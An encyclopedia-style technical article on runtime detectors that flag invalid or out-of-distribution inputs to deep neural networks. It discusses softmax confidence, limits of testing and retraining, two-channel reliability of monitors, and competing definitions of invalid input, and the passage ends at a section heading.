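# Runtime detection of invalid inputs as a fail-safe for deep neural networks

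## Networks that answer every input, and the idea of failing safely

Runtime detection of invalid inputs is a safety technique for software that contains a deep neural network. Such a network is a program with many numerical settings, often millions. Engineers train it by giving it many examples with known answers and adjusting the settings until its output mostly matches. These networks are used to read road signs, steer experimental cars and sort medical images, but they return an answer for any input of the right size, including pictures unrelated to their task. The technique therefore adds a detector, which checks each input while the system is in use. When an input fails the check, the system discards the network's answer and takes a safer action, called the fallback, such as handing control to a person. The network, detector and fallback together make up a fail-safe system.

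The idea comes from programmers, who have long checked data before acting on it, and from safety engineers, who have long designed machines to be harmless when they break down. Neither practice is easy to apply to neural networks.

### A classifier and its confidence

Take a network that reads traffic signs from a car's camera. It is a classifier: a function f that takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list, say forty kinds of sign. An image here is just an array of numbers. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The numbers pass through layers of simple arithmetic, and the last layer produces a raw score z for each kind of sign. A standard final step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

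p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The label is the sign with the largest p, and that value is the network's confidence. After training, the settings usually stay fixed, and the network only computes f for each new image. Engineers call this computation inference, so a check "at inference time" or "at run time" happens while the car is driving.

Now suppose the camera picks up a commercial logo by the roadside. *Data Sanity Check for Deep Learning Systems via Learnt Assertions* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this case to introduce the problem. The logo is an array of the same size as any sign, so the network computes forty raw scores as usual, and the car treats the logo as the sign with the largest score. None of the labels means "this is not a sign", and the forty values of p must add up to one whatever the picture contains.

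The network can give high confidence to a picture that resembles no sign at all, because softmax confidence depends only on the differences between the raw scores. With three kinds of sign, scores of 6, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 99%, and so do scores of −4, −9 and −10, which are each ten lower. Confidence is therefore high whenever one score is well above the others, even if all of them are low. Training does not prevent high confidence on unfamiliar pictures, since it corrects the scores only on the training pictures.

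*Deep Verifier Networks* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. The network labelled a view of Vienna from a conference website "horse" with high confidence. The paper also cites a 2017 finding by Hendrycks and Gimpel that networks trained on handwritten digits can assign 91% confidence to random noise. These are selected cases, and Hendrycks and Gimpel also found, as Che and colleagues report, that confidence is usually higher on images like the training data than on anomalous ones. It is therefore reasonable to suspect an input when confidence is low, but high confidence is little proof that the input is valid.

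Lu and colleagues report that adding a forty-first label, "not a sign", detects invalid inputs poorly and may disturb the network's accuracy on its original task. One difficulty is that engineers would need training examples of non-signs, which include everything else a camera can see. Invalid inputs can also appear in public datasets. Lu and colleagues found handwritten digits among the clothing pictures in the Fashion-MNIST test set supplied with one version of the programming tool Keras.

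### Input checks in ordinary software

In ordinary software, the usual defence is input validation, a set of checks that run before the program acts on its data. A web form with a date-of-birth field can check the type (whether the entry is a date), the range (whether it falls between 1900 and today) and the format (day, month, year). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *DeepRoad*, a 2018 paper on self-driving software, that web applications also filter their input to block attacks, such as text containing hidden program code.

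Programmers also put similar checks inside the program. An assertion is a statement that must hold at a given line; if it does not, the program stops or reports the problem. Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a function that computes the square root of the logarithm of x. One assertion before the logarithm requires x > 0, and another before the square root requires the logarithm to be at least zero. The input 0.5 passes the first check but fails the second, because its logarithm is about −0.69, so the program halts before it produces an invalid result.

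Stopping like this can count as good behaviour. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019), a review of safety methods for machine learning in cars, defines robustness as the degree to which a component still works correctly when it receives invalid inputs or operates in stressful conditions. By this definition, the square-root function works correctly when it rejects 0.5.

Conventional programs can check their inputs because a programmer can state the rule for a valid one. A square-root function, for example, can reject negative numbers because they have no real square root. Nobody has an equivalent rule for "a picture of a traffic sign". Zhang and colleagues consider two candidate rules for image networks and reject both. Accepting any colour image of 640 by 480 pixels is easy to check, but it would also admit pictures of logos, walls and clouds. Accepting only images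 in the training set would exclude every new photograph of a stop sign, making the network useless. A workable rule lies somewhere between the two. It would have to define, in terms of pixel values, a set of images that includes signs that are tilted, faded or half hidden by a branch. Writing it would mean solving much of the problem that the network was built to solve.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define validity statistically, treating an input as valid if it comes from the same source of images as the training data. They estimate this by measuring how far the input lies from training images. Other researchers define validity differently, and the choice considerably affects what a detector can achieve.

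### Faults, errors, failures and a red signal

Safety engineering has terms for what happens when a bad input gets through. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the usual reference for them. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for years until some input activates them.

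In the sign reader, the fault is a gap in what the network learned, spread over its settings in a way that nobody can point to. The logo activates it. The label "stop" for a logo is then an error in the state of the car, and if the car brakes hard on a clear road, that is a failure. Between the wrong label and the braking there is a little time, and a detector has to use it. Avizienis and colleagues call an error latent as long as no signal reveals it, and detected once one does. They also separate fault removal, which reduces the number and severity of faults, from fault tolerance, which avoids failures while the faults are still there. Testing and retraining a network belong to fault removal. A detector with a fallback is fault tolerance. (Papers on machine learning use "error" more loosely, for any wrong answer, and the phrase "error-inducing input" follows that habit: it means an input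 on which the deployed network's answer is wrong.)

Railway signalling is a clear example of failing safely. In the US, the eCFR's *Part 236* requires nearly all control circuits that affect train safety to follow the closed-circuit principle. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Principle, closed circuit*, defines this as a circuit that normally carries current and puts whatever it controls into its "most restrictive condition" when the current is lost. In a common arrangement, a current runs through the rails and holds a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the position that permits a green light. A train on the track diverts the current through its wheels and axles, and a broken rail or a power cut interrupts it. In each case the relay drops and the signal turns red. The circuit works without identifying the cause, because the dangerous conditions and most breakdowns have the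 same effect on the current.

Even this design is known to fail when rust, sand or grease stops a train's wheels from diverting the current. The eCFR does not treat this as a breach of the rule, but it requires other precautions wherever the railway knows of the condition.

A neural network has no equivalent of the current whose loss makes the relay fall. An unfamiliar image doesn't interrupt its operation, and it outputs wrong labels in the same form and at the same speed as right ones, sometimes with the same confidence. Designers therefore have to build a separate mechanism to do the relay's job.

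"Fail-safe" has a more modest meaning than it suggests. Avizienis and colleagues apply it to a system whose failures are all minor, to an acceptable extent, where a minor failure is one whose harm costs about as much as correct service is worth. A train that waits at a red signal on an empty track is still a failure of the railway, since delivering no service counts as incorrect service. It is just a cheap one. Two neighbouring terms describe other ways to behave:

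- A fail-silent system stops producing output when something goes wrong. A sign reader of this sort would show the driver nothing.
- A fail-operational system keeps its essential function going after a fault, perhaps at a reduced level. The sign reader might fall back on speed limits stored in a map.

Whether a network can safely withhold its output depends on the system around it. A blank traffic-sign display does little harm while a driver is watching the road. But if the car obeys signs by itself, it will drive through a stop sign when the network gives no output, and losing the output of a steering network in the middle of a bend is even worse. Such systems need to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a failure, at least for the seconds it takes to slow down or hand over control.

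### The detection loop

Nearly all the detectors in this field fit one simple loop, which runs again for every input:

1. An input x arrives, and the network computes its answer f(x).
2. The detector computes a score s(x), a single number meant to show how far the input or the network's handling of it departs from normal.
3. The system compares the score with a threshold that engineers chose beforehand.
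4. If the score is on the acceptable side, the answer goes on to the rest of the system. If it is beyond the threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the fallback takes over.

Some designs run the detector before the network and skip computing f(x) after an alarm. Other designs raise the alarm when the score is low. Che and colleagues, for example, score how plausible the image is given the label the classifier chose, and reject images that score below the threshold.

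Much depends on step 3. In the *DeepRoad* experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 600 images each of sunny, rainy and snowy driving and measured their distance from sunny training images. With the threshold at 2.5, the check rejected all of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. Most sunny images lay between 0 and 3, and almost all the rainy and snowy ones lay above 2, so no threshold could separate the groups cleanly. Lowering the threshold to 2 would have rejected nearly all the snowy images but also more of the sunny ones, and raising it to 3 would have rejected fewer of both. The experiment sorted images by weather and did not establish whether a steering network would have made mistakes on the rejected images.

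Che and colleagues use another common method, setting their threshold to accept 95% of a held-out set of familiar images. This requires no examples of bad input, but by design it flags about one familiar image in twenty. That rate may be tolerable for a photo archive but is hard to accept in a car whose camera delivers many frames a second.

The idea of detecting invalid inputs came to deep learning from both machine-learning research and software testing. Machine-learning researchers were already trying to recognise out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, by 2017, when Hendrycks and Gimpel published their results on confidence. *DeepRoad*, first circulated by Zhang and colleagues in February 2018, initially presented only a way to test steering networks before use, by generating snowy and rainy versions of sunny driving scenes. The version presented that September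 added an input check, because a network can work perfectly in sunshine and fail on a snow-covered road where the lane marks have disappeared. A car that detected such conditions could advise the driver to take over. Zhang and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, existing systems built on deep networks did not validate their inputs.

Two papers in 2019 proposed checking the network's internal layers instead of the input image. *Deep Validation* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) targets corner cases, the rare but realistic inputs on which a network may fail. Lu and colleagues built SaneDL, a tool that inserts learned checks, similar to the assertions programmers write in code, between layers. They required that any such check leave the original network's performance on valid inputs unchanged and add little computing time, since many of these systems have to respond in real time.

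## Why testing and debugging before deployment are not enough

Wu and colleagues built Deep Validation because they doubted that engineers could remove every error from a network by testing and repairing it. Most earlier work on unreliable networks had sought better ways to find errors and train them away. But a network learns its own rules for telling classes apart, and nobody can translate the millions of parameters that encode those rules into readable logic. Wu and colleagues concluded that building a network without faults is almost impossible for now, so a deployed system also has to detect inputs that its network will get wrong.

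Five claims lie behind this conclusion:

1. Nobody can write a full specification for a task like reading road signs, so testers have nothing complete to test against.
2. Tests cover a tiny sample of the possible inputs, and showing that errors are very rare takes an impractical number of them.
3. Retraining a network on the errors that testers find does not locate a fault, and does not guarantee that the fault is gone.
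4. Inputs change after the network goes into use.
5. A system can recognise some errors as they happen, even though nobody foresaw them.

Together these claims support using a detector in addition to testing, not in place of it. Every detector misses some errors, so a network that makes more errors will also pass more of them on to the rest of the system. The claims also don't show that any particular detector works, and each detector's effectiveness has to be measured.

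### Testing without a full specification

Nobody can write a rule for what counts as a picture of a sign or list the right answer for every picture. Pei, Wang and colleagues argue in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that completely specifying how a car should drive in different conditions would mean recreating the logic of a human driver.

The usual measures of how thorough testing is also fail for neural networks. For ordinary software, testers often measure the share of a program's statements that their tests have run. An image network runs all its statements on every picture, so a single test scores 100%. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard for electronic systems, calls for code inspections and coverage measurements of this kind. Borg and colleagues conclude that neither suits a component whose behaviour may depend on hundreds of millions of learned numbers.

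Testers can still find many errors without a full specification. Pei and colleagues built five tools that check only whether a network's answer stays the same after a change that should not matter, such as slightly dimmer light. One of the tools, DeepXplore, searches for tests that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left idle. It starts from an existing image, computes the change that would most strongly activate an idle unit, and then adjusts that change until it is realistic, for instance by brightening every pixel equally. Another, DeepTest, adds rain and fog to driving scenes. The tools found thousands of errors in systems ranging from malware detectors to the commercial image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft. But Pei and colleagues acknowledge that generating tests cannot guarantee finding every error.

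Formal verification can give guarantees because it proves a property for a whole range of inputs. Suppose one unit in a network computes 2x, another computes −x, and the output is their sum. For x between 0 and 1, a crude method adds the units' ranges, 0 to 2 and −1 to 0, to get −1 to 2. The true output range is 0 to 1. ReluVal, another of the five tools, gets this tighter answer by carrying the formulas 2x and −x through the calculation along with the ranges. If the result is still too wide, it splits the input range in half and repeats the calculation on each part. If the final output range contains no unsafe output, no input in the original input range can produce one.

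Formal verification works well when engineers can specify the inputs that matter. The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu uses networks that take in quantities such as the distance, speed and approach angle of another aircraft, so a proof can cover every approach speed from 0 to 500 mph. For camera images, the tools prove something about variations of one photograph, for example that rotating it by up to five degrees never changes its label. Pei and colleagues say they check individual inputs and hope the guarantees extend to others. A sign seen through a dirty windscreen may not be close to any photograph that anyone has checked. The lack of a full input specification is therefore a much more serious obstacle for networks that interpret images than for networks with a few well-understood inputs.

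### How many tests would be enough

Suppose a network is wrong on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. Testers draw n inputs at random from the same source and label them. The chance that the network gets every one right is (1 − p)^n. If it does, the testers can ask how large p could be before such a clean result would be surprising. Counting anything with a chance below 5% as surprising, they solve

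(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is approximately p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a network makes no errors in n tests, we can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 3/n. Claiming a rate below one in a million takes about three million labelled inputs with no errors. That target is still lenient for a car, because a network that reads ten images a second could meet it and still make an error about every 28 hours.

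*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by people in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. Any real fleet will have some fatal crashes, which increase the required mileage. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars' death rate is 20% below the human rate, if it is, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

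Aviation sets even stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA Langley Research Center, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

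This arithmetic applies to any system, but engineers have less additional evidence to draw on when the system is a neural network. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer with no earlier opinion, after watching a system run for t hours without failure, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. Even odds on a billion hours of safe running would require a billion hours of watching, unless the observer had strong reasons for confidence at the start. In conventional engineering, those reasons include a simple design and small changes to a product that already has a good record. Littlewood and Strigini thought that such reasons supported only modest claims for complex software, and they support even less for a neural network because nobody can read its design.

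*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, criticises Kalra and Paddock's calculation for ignoring everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before the first test drive, so the post prefers to consider how much the driving adds to that confidence. This is the more realistic question, but according to the post, people still claim great safety on the basis of "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

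Testing can be enough when the reliability target is modest, but the shortage of tests matters where a single error can kill. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a fleet of 100 cars could drive enough within a month to show that it crashes no more often than human drivers do, if it had no crashes. Showing the same for deaths would take far longer, because deaths are much rarer than reported crashes. An app that sorts holiday photographs and is allowed one error per thousand pictures needs only about 3,000 tests without an error.

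The 3/n rule also requires test inputs to be representative, which makes it hard to combine with test generators. If a kind of image turns up once in 100,000 frames, a random test set of 10,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of it. A generator can produce hundreds of examples and reveal errors much sooner. But the resulting test set no longer resembles the images the camera will record, so the error rate on it is not a valid estimate of the error rate on the road.

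Larger and more accurate networks do not remove the difficulty either, because by the same rule, a network with one-tenth the error rate needs ten times as many tests to confirm that rate.

### Retraining without finding the fault

A programmer who finds a failing input can trace it through the code to a particular line, correct that line, and explain why the correction works for similar inputs. Tian's *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (2021) observes that ordinary debugging and repair methods work badly on neural networks, which have no such path of branches and variables to follow. *Enhancing the Reliability of Intelligent Software Systems Through Novel Automated Testing Approaches*, a thesis from the City University of Hong Kong, likewise states that repair is difficult because the root cause is hard to find.

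Engineers usually respond by adding the failing images to the training set, with correct labels, and training again. This adjusts settings that the network also uses for every other image, so it can fix one error and create another. A bad fix can also make ordinary software worse by any amount, as Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards without failure. For the sign reader, the count of three million therefore starts again after each retraining. Engineers can reuse some of the old test images, but not the ones they have just trained on. If they keep choosing whichever version does best on the same images, the score on those images becomes a worse guide to performance on new ones.

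Repair also brings diminishing returns, even when every fix succeeds. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure records from the testing of a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the rest become harder and harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

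Debugging can remove most of a program's failures, but the rare ones take far longer to find. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend to the flight requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The program would need 23 repairs to meet it, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. Retraining similarly removes many errors from a network, but it is a poor way to deal with the rare errors that remain in a well-tested system.

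### When the inputs change

All of these calculations assume that inputs after deployment come from the same source as the test inputs. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers had no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) describes studies of neural networks that find polyps, small growths in the bowel, in medical images. The networks found significantly fewer polyps when the images came from a different hospital or had different lighting, even though their developers had used training methods meant to help with such changes. Other diagnostic networks did badly on skin tones that were scarce in their training data or on images from unfamiliar equipment.

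Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues doubt that anyone can collect tests from every setting in which a network might be used. A complete set would require an accurate model of all the images the network could receive, and they consider building that model as hard as training a network that never fails on new data.

A second objection, and the most serious, is that today's largest networks have seen so much data that few inputs are new to them. The published evidence does not settle this. In 2025 Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues judged that networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, still lacked the resilience that many applications need. But the studies they cite date from about 2019 to 2024, and many concern networks much smaller and weaker than current ones. A given change of lighting probably causes fewer errors now than it did in those studies. Still, the case for a detector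 requires only that some changes cause errors and that engineers cannot list all of them beforehand.

Engineers can also forbid a system's use in conditions they have not tested. A carmaker might state that its traffic-sign classifier is not meant for snow. The car then needs a way to detect snow, which is itself a runtime check.

### Recognising an error nobody foresaw

To test for fog before deployment, an engineer has to think of fog and then find or make foggy pictures. A detector only has to check the image the camera has just taken. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues see this as an advantage of what they call runtime verification, which uses the system's own inputs as test cases, so nobody has to invent them. But because these inputs arrive without labels, a detector cannot compare the network's answer with the right one and has to use a substitute, such as how far the image lies from the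 training data.

*DeepRoad* picked out rainy scenes by comparing them only with sunny ones, which shows that a detector can flag conditions missing from the training data. However, a network can handle some unusual images correctly and get some ordinary ones wrong. For example, it may misread a clean, well-lit sign that looks much like those it trained on, and a detector that looks for unusual images is unlikely to flag that sign. A detector can therefore be expected to catch only some unforeseen errors, and the share varies with the detector and the task.

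### The detector needs testing too

Most detectors for neural networks are themselves trained, so the arguments against relying on tests of the network seem to apply equally to the detector. If nobody can show that the network is reliable enough, it is unclear why anyone should trust a second learned component to supervise it.

Part of the reply is that the detector can be much less reliable than the whole system needs to be. The risk that remains is

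P(error gets through) = P(network is wrong) × P(detector misses it, given that the network is wrong)

If the network is wrong on one input in 1,000 and the detector misses one in 100 of those errors, one input in 100,000 leads to an undetected error, which is far below the failure rate of either component alone.

By the 3/n rule, showing that the detector misses fewer than one error in 100 takes about 300 error-inducing inputs, and the detector has to catch them all. Because the network makes one error per 1,000 inputs, collecting 300 takes about 300,000 labelled inputs. Testers would need the same number to show directly that the complete system makes fewer than one undetected error per 100,000 inputs. Testing the detector separately therefore saves no labelled inputs unless testers have an easier way to collect errors that resemble the real ones.

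Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues accept that monitors need testing, but argue that this is easier than testing the network. A monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict, so testers can artificially alter ordinary images and check whether it flags them. This test is easier, but it measures whether the monitor detects artificial changes, while the formula needs the share of the network's real errors that the monitor misses.

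Measuring the detector's miss rate on whatever bad inputs are available and multiplying it by the network's error rate can give a wrong estimate of how often errors go undetected. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of a car's images are clear and 10% are foggy, and that within each weather condition the detector's misses are unrelated to the network's errors.

| Images | Share of all images | Network is wrong | Detector misses a bad input | Undetected errors |
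|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Foggy | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| All images | 100% | 1.09% | 5.9% | 0.50% |

Multiplying the two averages, 1.09% and 5.9%, predicts undetected errors on 0.064% of images. The actual rate is 0.50%, about eight times as high, because the network makes most of its errors in fog, where the detector also performs worst.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general rule for two components, or channels, A and B. Let θ_A(x) be the chance that A fails on input x, which measures how difficult that input is for A, and define θ_B(x) in the same way. The chance that both fail on a random input is then

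p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the average failure rates. The last term, the covariance, is positive when the two channels tend to struggle with the same inputs. A detector's designers hope for a negative one, with the detector at its sharpest where the network is weakest. Without measuring the two together, nobody can tell which they have.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that a network and its detector may fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. On a million test inputs, the versions failed at an average rate of 0.0007, and their failures coincided far more often than independent failures would have. A network and its detector often have more in common than those programs did. They may learn from the same images, and many detectors use the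 network's internal values. If a certain kind of sign is mislabeled in the training set, the network will learn the mistake and the detector will probably score such signs as normal.

A modest amount of testing cannot rule out correlated failures between programs. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure probability by a factor of several hundred.

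Dependence between the channels makes the second one less valuable, but still useful. In the fog example, the detector catches more than half of the network's errors. Littlewood and Rushby similarly argue that diverse software can bring considerable benefits, but that there is little evidence for predicting how large they will be in a particular system. The objection therefore rules out any claim of very high reliability that rests on multiplying two separately measured rates, but not the smaller claim that a detector reduces errors by an amount measured in realistic conditions.

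### A second channel that might be perfect

Multiplication is legitimate for one kind of second channel. Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its primary system, which can shut the reactor down, had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of them were correct. The requirement was instead that it fail on at most one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor needed shutting down. A secondary system, wired in hardware, could also shut the reactor down, and it was simple enough that one could seriously suggest it had no design faults.

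Let p_A again be the chance that the complex channel A fails on a random occasion. But let p_B now be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one occasion on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, namely that it fails every time A does. The system can then fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary with the occasion, so knowing that A has just failed on a hard case does not make it any more likely. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

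P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

Assessors do not know either number exactly, and a mistake in the requirements could affect both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance C for common causes, which gives a bound of about C + p_A × p_B. With C at one in 100,000, p_A at one in 1,000 and p_B at one in 100, the bound is about two failures in 100,000 occasions. These values are assessors' judgements rather than measured frequencies, but each is achievable. Testing can support a value of p_A down to about one in 10,000, and mathematical proof and close analysis of a small design can provide evidence that B is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*.

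This result does not help with a typical learned detector. Its designers know that it is imperfect, because they chose a threshold that lets some bad inputs through, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just p_A, the failure rate of the network alone. The detector may still be useful, but engineers have to measure its benefit. A simple rule outside the network is a better candidate. For example, a short program could reject any speed at which the car could not stop within the distance that its radar shows to be clear. Engineers might prove that the program does what they specified, though it would still fail to protect the car if the radar were faulty.

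Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to monitors that watch a working system and raise an alarm, which is closer to what a detector does. A monitor with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being imperfect would greatly reduce the rate of undetected failures, provided that it shares few parts, such as sensors, with the system. But it adds the risk of unnecessary alarms. Where these are dangerous, the chance that the monitor has a flaw that causes them may need to be far smaller, perhaps one in a million, unless long testing shows that they are rare.

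Two incidents on Airbus aircraft show that a monitor's effectiveness depends heavily on what it checks. In February 2005, two engines of an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A faulty computer had been generating the right commands for the fuel pumps but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed, and they had not both failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to avoid false alarms. They suggest that a monitor of how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have raised the alarm much earlier, with little risk of a false one.

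In the other case, American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor on the A300 raised a false alarm. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The alarm triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to regain control. The monitor worked as its designers had specified, so proving that its code met the specification would not have revealed the problem.

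A detector that rejects images because they differ from the training data could fail in the same way, since an unusual scene may be real and urgent, and the network may be able to handle it. Flawless code would not prevent this, because the fault would lie in the choice of what to check. Littlewood and Rushby consider choosing good properties to check a large part of the challenge in building a monitor. For a neural network, that choice begins with deciding what makes an input invalid.

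## What makes an input invalid

Researchers use "invalid" in at least four senses. An input can violate the system's written conditions of use, differ from the training data, lead the network to a wrong answer, or have no right answer. A foggy photograph of a stop sign can violate the conditions of use and differ from the training data, yet still be classified correctly. One detector may therefore reject it and another accept it while both work as designed.

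### Four definitions

An input is outside the operational design domain (ODD) if it arises in conditions that the designers' written description of the system's intended use does not cover. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. Its ODD requires, among other things, that the aircraft be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, bank by no more than ten degrees and fly in clear daylight. A short program can check the distance and bank angle using other instruments. The image collection held no record of the weather, so the paper's ODD check covered only the aircraft's position and angles.

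An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the training examples. Researchers describe a source as a probability distribution over images x and their correct labels y, and this distribution can change in two ways. In a covariate shift, the appearance of the images changes, as when fog covers a road sign. P(x) is different, but P(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. In a semantic shift, the content changes, and the correct labels are ones that never occurred in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that was trained only on cats and dogs and so cannot correctly label an aeroplane.

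It is often unclear where a distribution ends. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in steps. A standard network labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% of successively brighter versions. The definition does not determine at which step the photographs become OOD. By convention, researchers usually count the official test set as in-distribution and take their OOD examples from elsewhere or make them by altering test images.

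The third definition concerns one particular network f. If Ω(x) is the right answer for input x, Guérin and colleagues define the model scope as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

An input outside the model scope is error-inducing. The scope changes whenever engineers retrain the network, and nobody can compute it at run time because that would require knowing the correct answers.

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use "out-of-model-scope" differently, for an input in which the network has not picked up enough of the features that the task depends on, such as the edges of the runway. If a network gave the right position for a runway by relying on the colour of the haze, the input would be inside the model scope as Guérin and colleagues define it, but outside it for Valentin and colleagues. From here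 on, "model scope" has Guérin and colleagues' meaning.

The fourth definition depends on human judgement. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one to which an expert in the field can "confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". An image can be invalid because it belongs to none of the classes, like a car shown to an animal classifier, or because it is too degraded for an expert to recognise. A valid image does not have to look realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look absurd and still be recognisable as an animal.

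The four definitions overlap only partly. If an image belongs to none of the classes, every answer the network can give is wrong, so the image is also outside the model scope. Most other combinations are possible. For example, training images can be outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the 12,212 training images in their runway collection met the ODD's limits on position and angle. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training images can also be outside the model scope, because classifiers rarely label all their training data correctly. One network that Guérin and colleagues used mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images.

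### Five hard cases

The table applies the definitions to five inputs. It assumes that the network learned from clear, unaltered images of its own task.

| Input | Outside the ODD? | Out-of-distribution? | Outside the model scope? | Semantically invalid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit given to a clothing classifier | Yes | Yes, changed content | Yes | Yes |
| Foggy image that the network gets right | Only if the ODD excludes fog | Yes, changed appearance | No | No |
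| Clear, ordinary image that the network gets wrong | No | No | Yes | No |
| Image with two defensible labels | No | No | Depends on the label on record | Depends on the image |
| Image that an attacker has altered to fool the network | Usually not | Disputed | Yes | No |

The digit is the only case on which all four definitions agree, and even there the usual convention can give the wrong result. Lu and colleagues found stray digits in one copy of Fashion-MNIST. A researcher who used that copy and counted the whole test set as in-distribution would record a false alarm each time a detector correctly flagged a digit.

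The foggy image and the clear one are the two cases in which looking for unfamiliar images gives the wrong verdict.

Images with two defensible labels are common. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with a thousand classes, show objects from more than one class. Li and colleagues found that networks are much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet photographs. Detectors that rely on the network's uncertainty therefore tend to confuse them with OOD images. Given one photograph of each kind, such detectors rated the OOD one as more suspicious only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) created images of digits and clothing with several correct labels and tested 16 detectors on them. Some detectors were better at recognising ambiguous images, and others at recognising corrupted ones.

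The model scope can accommodate such images if Ω(x) is a set of acceptable answers and the network is correct whenever f(x) belongs to it. Semantic validity depends on the kind of ambiguity. A person can confidently label a picture of a desk and a chair as either, but may be unable to decide whether a scrawled digit is a 4 or a 9. An alarm can be useful even when both answers are defensible, because a car must still choose a speed if a smudged sign could read 30 or 80.

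Researchers disagree about how to classify adversarial attacks. The attacker makes changes too small for people to notice, so the image remains semantically valid. Guérin and colleagues report that the literature treats attacks as a third kind of OOD input, alongside changed content and changed appearance. Dario and colleagues count them as errors on in-distribution data. Under either classification, the image is outside the model scope if and only if the attack succeeds.

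### Whether a detector should target errors

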